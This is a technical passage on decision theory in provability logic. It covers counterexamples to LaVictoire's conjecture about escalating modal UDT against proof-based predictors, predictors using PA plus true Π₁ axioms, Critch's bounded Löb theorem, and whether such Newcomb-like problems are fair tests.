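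Escalating to stronger proof systems does not fix the agent's failure in Newcomb's problem. In a calculation on the chain, an escalating agent that searches for proofs about one-boxing first two-boxes against a predictor that uses PA, and gets $1,000. By its sixth search, the agent's system is strong enough to prove that the box is empty. If the predictor searches in PA+100, the agent one-boxes and gets nothing. In both cases, the agent's default action no longer affects the outcome.

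LaVictoire conjectured that escalating modal UDT would do well if the predictor was strong enough. Suppose that she searches in PA+m, where m is greater than the number of searches the agent makes, and that the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and her predictions. He conjectured that:

1. The predictor is right, meaning that PA+m proves which action the agent takes.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff, if one compares only cases where the predictor is right.

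*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts of the conjecture. The conjecture was plausible because PA+m proves that all the systems the agent uses are consistent.

### A predictor in PA+100 that fails

The counterexample to the first part has two actions, alpha and beta. In the program below, `provable_100` reports whether PA+100 proves a statement:

```
def U():
    if A() == alpha:
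        if provable_100("A() == beta"):
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5
```

The agent gets 10 only by taking alpha although PA+100 proves that it takes beta. The first four searches go as follows:

1. Does PA+1 prove that alpha yields 10? If it did, the agent would take alpha, and the proof would be right only if PA+100 had proved the falsehood that it takes beta. So the search fails.
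2. Does PA+2 prove that beta yields 10? It does not, because beta yields 5.
3. Does PA+3 prove that alpha yields 5? It does not, because alpha yields 10 or 0.
4. Does PA+4 prove that beta yields 5? It does, and the agent takes beta.

(As before, soundness rules out a spurious proof in the second and third searches.)

So the agent takes beta, but PA+100 cannot prove that it does. Everything PA+100 proves holds in all its models, so to show this it is enough to find a model of PA+100 in which the agent takes alpha. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+100 has a model in which the sentence "PA+100 is inconsistent" is true. Such a model is non-standard, meaning that it contains other numbers besides the ordinary ones, and one of these extra numbers codes a supposed proof of a contradiction in PA+100.

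Inside this model, the supposed proof can be verified in PA, so PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that PA+100 proves everything, including that the agent takes beta, so PA proves "alpha yields 10". The agent's first search succeeds, and the agent takes alpha in this model.

In the chain of worlds, this model corresponds to world 100. The agent takes alpha at worlds 0 to 101 and beta from world 102 onwards, so PA+102 is the first theory in the sequence that proves its action. Giving the predictor PA+102 would not let her predict the agent, because her proof system is part of the problem the agent reasons about. If she searches for proofs in PA+m, where m is any number large enough for the conjecture, predicting the agent requires PA+(m+2).

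The refutation does not depend on escalation, since ordinary modal UDT searching in PA also takes alpha up to world 101 and beta afterwards. The order of the two actions does not change the final result either.

### A constant agent that does better

For the second part of the conjecture, the universe exchanges the payoffs 10 and 0:

```
def U():
    if A() == alpha:
        if provable_100("A() == beta"):
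            return 0
        return 10
    return 5
```

Now alpha yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes beta. To prove that alpha yields 10, the agent's first search would have to show that if the agent takes alpha, PA+100 does not prove that it takes beta. PA+1 cannot show this, because it cannot prove that PA+100 is consistent. The second and third searches fail for the same reasons as before. The fourth finds that beta yields 5, so the agent takes beta.

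This time the predictor is right. The agent takes beta from world 4 of the chain onwards, so PA+4 proves that it takes beta, and so does PA+100. But an agent that always takes alpha gets 10, since PA+100 is sound and does not prove that this agent takes beta. Alpha is therefore the best action for an agent that the predictor predicts correctly, but escalating modal UDT takes beta.

This is Fallenstein's modified five-and-ten problem, except for the predictor's strength. Ordinary modal UDT solves it if it searches in PA+101 and tries alpha first. At world 101 the agent takes alpha and gets 10, and its first search succeeds at every later world. Escalating through stronger proof systems helps less here than using a uniformly strong one, because an escalating agent looks for the best outcomes first, when its proof systems are still weak.

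### Predictors who know all true Π₁ statements

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests strengthening the predictor in a different way, by letting it use PA+Π₁, which is PA with all true Π₁ statements added as axioms. A Π₁ statement says that every natural number has some property that a finite calculation can check. For example, the consistency of PA is a Π₁ statement because it says that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

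This system can predict modal UDT in every such universe. The statement that a given proof search by the agent fails is Π₁, since it says that no number codes the required proof. If the search fails, this statement is an axiom of PA+Π₁. If the search succeeds, some number codes the proof, and PA can verify it. PA+Π₁ therefore proves whether each search succeeds, and hence which action the agent takes. However, no program can list the axioms of PA+Π₁, so the predictor needs a halting oracle even to recognize them.

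The suggestion repairs only the first half of the conjecture. With the new predictor in the second universe above, PA+1 still cannot prove that alpha yields 10, because it cannot prove that PA+Π₁ is consistent. Escalating modal UDT therefore takes beta and gets 5, while the agent that always takes alpha still gets 10.

To benefit from an accurate predictor, an agent must be able to prove that the predictor is accurate. LaVictoire's *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives an example in Newcomb's problem. The agent is modal UDT and uses a halting oracle to search for proofs in ZFC. The predictor searches for proofs in PA+Π₁, which requires a second-level oracle, one that answers questions about programs that consult a halting oracle.

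The argument uses a lemma. If φ is built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not", then

ZFC proves φ ↔ "PA+Π₁ proves φ".

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. For the other direction, φ can be written as a disjunction of conjunctions of Π₁ statements and negated Π₁ statements. If φ is true, one of these conjunctions is true. Its Π₁ statements are then true and so are axioms of PA+Π₁, and each statement it negates has a counterexample that PA can verify. So PA+Π₁ proves φ, and ZFC can carry out this argument.

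"The agent one-boxes" is a statement of this kind, so ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if the predictor predicts one-boxing. The agent one-boxes and gets the million, as in the version with a length limit. If the agent and the predictor exchange proof systems, the agent can work out the prediction and two-boxes. The predictor proves this in ZFC, so the box is empty.

### Agents with limited proof search

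No real agent has an oracle. LaVictoire mentions a finite version of these cases in which the predictor and the agent both have limits on proof length, one much higher than the other. How much of the theory still holds in that version depends on whether an argument relies on a proof search succeeding or failing.

For searches that succeed, there is a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures the length of a proof in characters, because a proof of three lines is not short if one of the lines would not fit in any computer. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. In rough terms, the theorem is:

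If ⊢ □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then ⊢ p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The parameter k lets one argument cover programs with different limits. If p(k) is the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", the theorem implies that two copies cooperate once the limit is large enough. This result is counterintuitive because each copy seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that both will search up to the limit and then defect. Critch reports that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the question without hints all got it wrong at first.

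The two players can have different limits. Critch calls an agent G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever it can prove, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code, at a rate given by the function G. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate for all sufficiently large limits, even unequal ones, because finding a proof is enough to make each agent cooperate.

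Modal UDT also acts on failed proof searches. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search in PA fails, but if the search has a length limit, PA can always prove whether it succeeds by checking every candidate proof. That proof may, however, be longer than the predictor's own limit allows. A consistency axiom in the modal theory thus roughly corresponds to a higher length limit in the finite one, although the results do not carry over automatically.

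Nesov suggested that Slepnev's original agent might solve Drescher's problem unaided if it found a short proof that its one-boxing implies that the predictor will predict one-boxing. The agent could then decide before it had simulated the predictor, and she could follow its reasoning within her own limit.

An agent cannot always find the proof it needs before the predictor stops running it. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps, where N is a large random number with no short description. Writing N down takes about log N bits, so the predictor's source code is at least that long. Any proof about the universe has to contain this code, so it is also longer than log N. Trying all proofs up to a given length takes time exponential in that length, so the agent needs more than N steps to find the proof. If N is large but has a short definition, this argument does not apply, and an agent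 that takes its own running time into account can decide in time.

Later proposals replace proofs with probabilities. In one of Demski's approaches, the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a simulated betting market and chooses its policy from an early state of the market. At that stage, it can trust the predictor to be right but cannot yet calculate her prediction. A different algorithm estimates how likely it is that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A reader worried that such an agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent and then two-box after all. The algorithm's author had no proof that this could not happen.

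### Whether these problems are fair tests

Under the formal definition of fairness, Newcomb's problem with a proof-seeking predictor is unfair however strong the predictor's proof system is, because she rewards only the one-boxers whose choice her system can prove. A commenter on Drescher's problem made the same point about programs. The predictor can follow an agent that uses high-level reasoning but not one that simulates her, so the payoff depends on how the agent decides. The commenter still thought this was different from rewarding agents that choose alphabetically.

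Another objection concerns the extra axiom in Slepnev's version. The predictor has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, but the agent has no such axiom about the predictor's system. Giving the agent a matching axiom would not remove this advantage, because two systems that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent. Suppose S and T are two such systems. If S were inconsistent, T could prove that it is, and since T also proves that S is consistent, T would be inconsistent too. S can prove this implication. Since S also proves that T is consistent, S proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

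One can also deny that the agent makes a mistake. In Slepnev's version, and in LaVictoire's case where the agent searches in PA and the predictor in ZFC, the agent's system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* concedes that two-boxing may be right for such an agent, but still finds it worrying that the agent's system proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the system had proved both, one could dismiss the first as a spurious proof about an action not taken. This defence of two-boxing does not cover the version with second-level oracles, because the agent in that version has the consistency of ZFC, a true Π₁ statement, as an axiom.

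Drescher argued that the problem should be taken seriously because the same difficulty arises when several agents reason about one another. Slepnev defended it on more general grounds, saying that he had been slow to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept disputing its assumptions, and that he thought it more productive to work out what they imply.

Drescher's reason is the stronger one. People predict each other without running each other, and so would programs that read each other's code with limited time, so a predictor that works this way is hardly an artificial device for punishing a particular decision theory. The unfairness does limit what a loss shows. An agent that gets $1,000 from such a predictor may have made the best choice given what it could prove, and still have been the wrong kind of agent for the problem.
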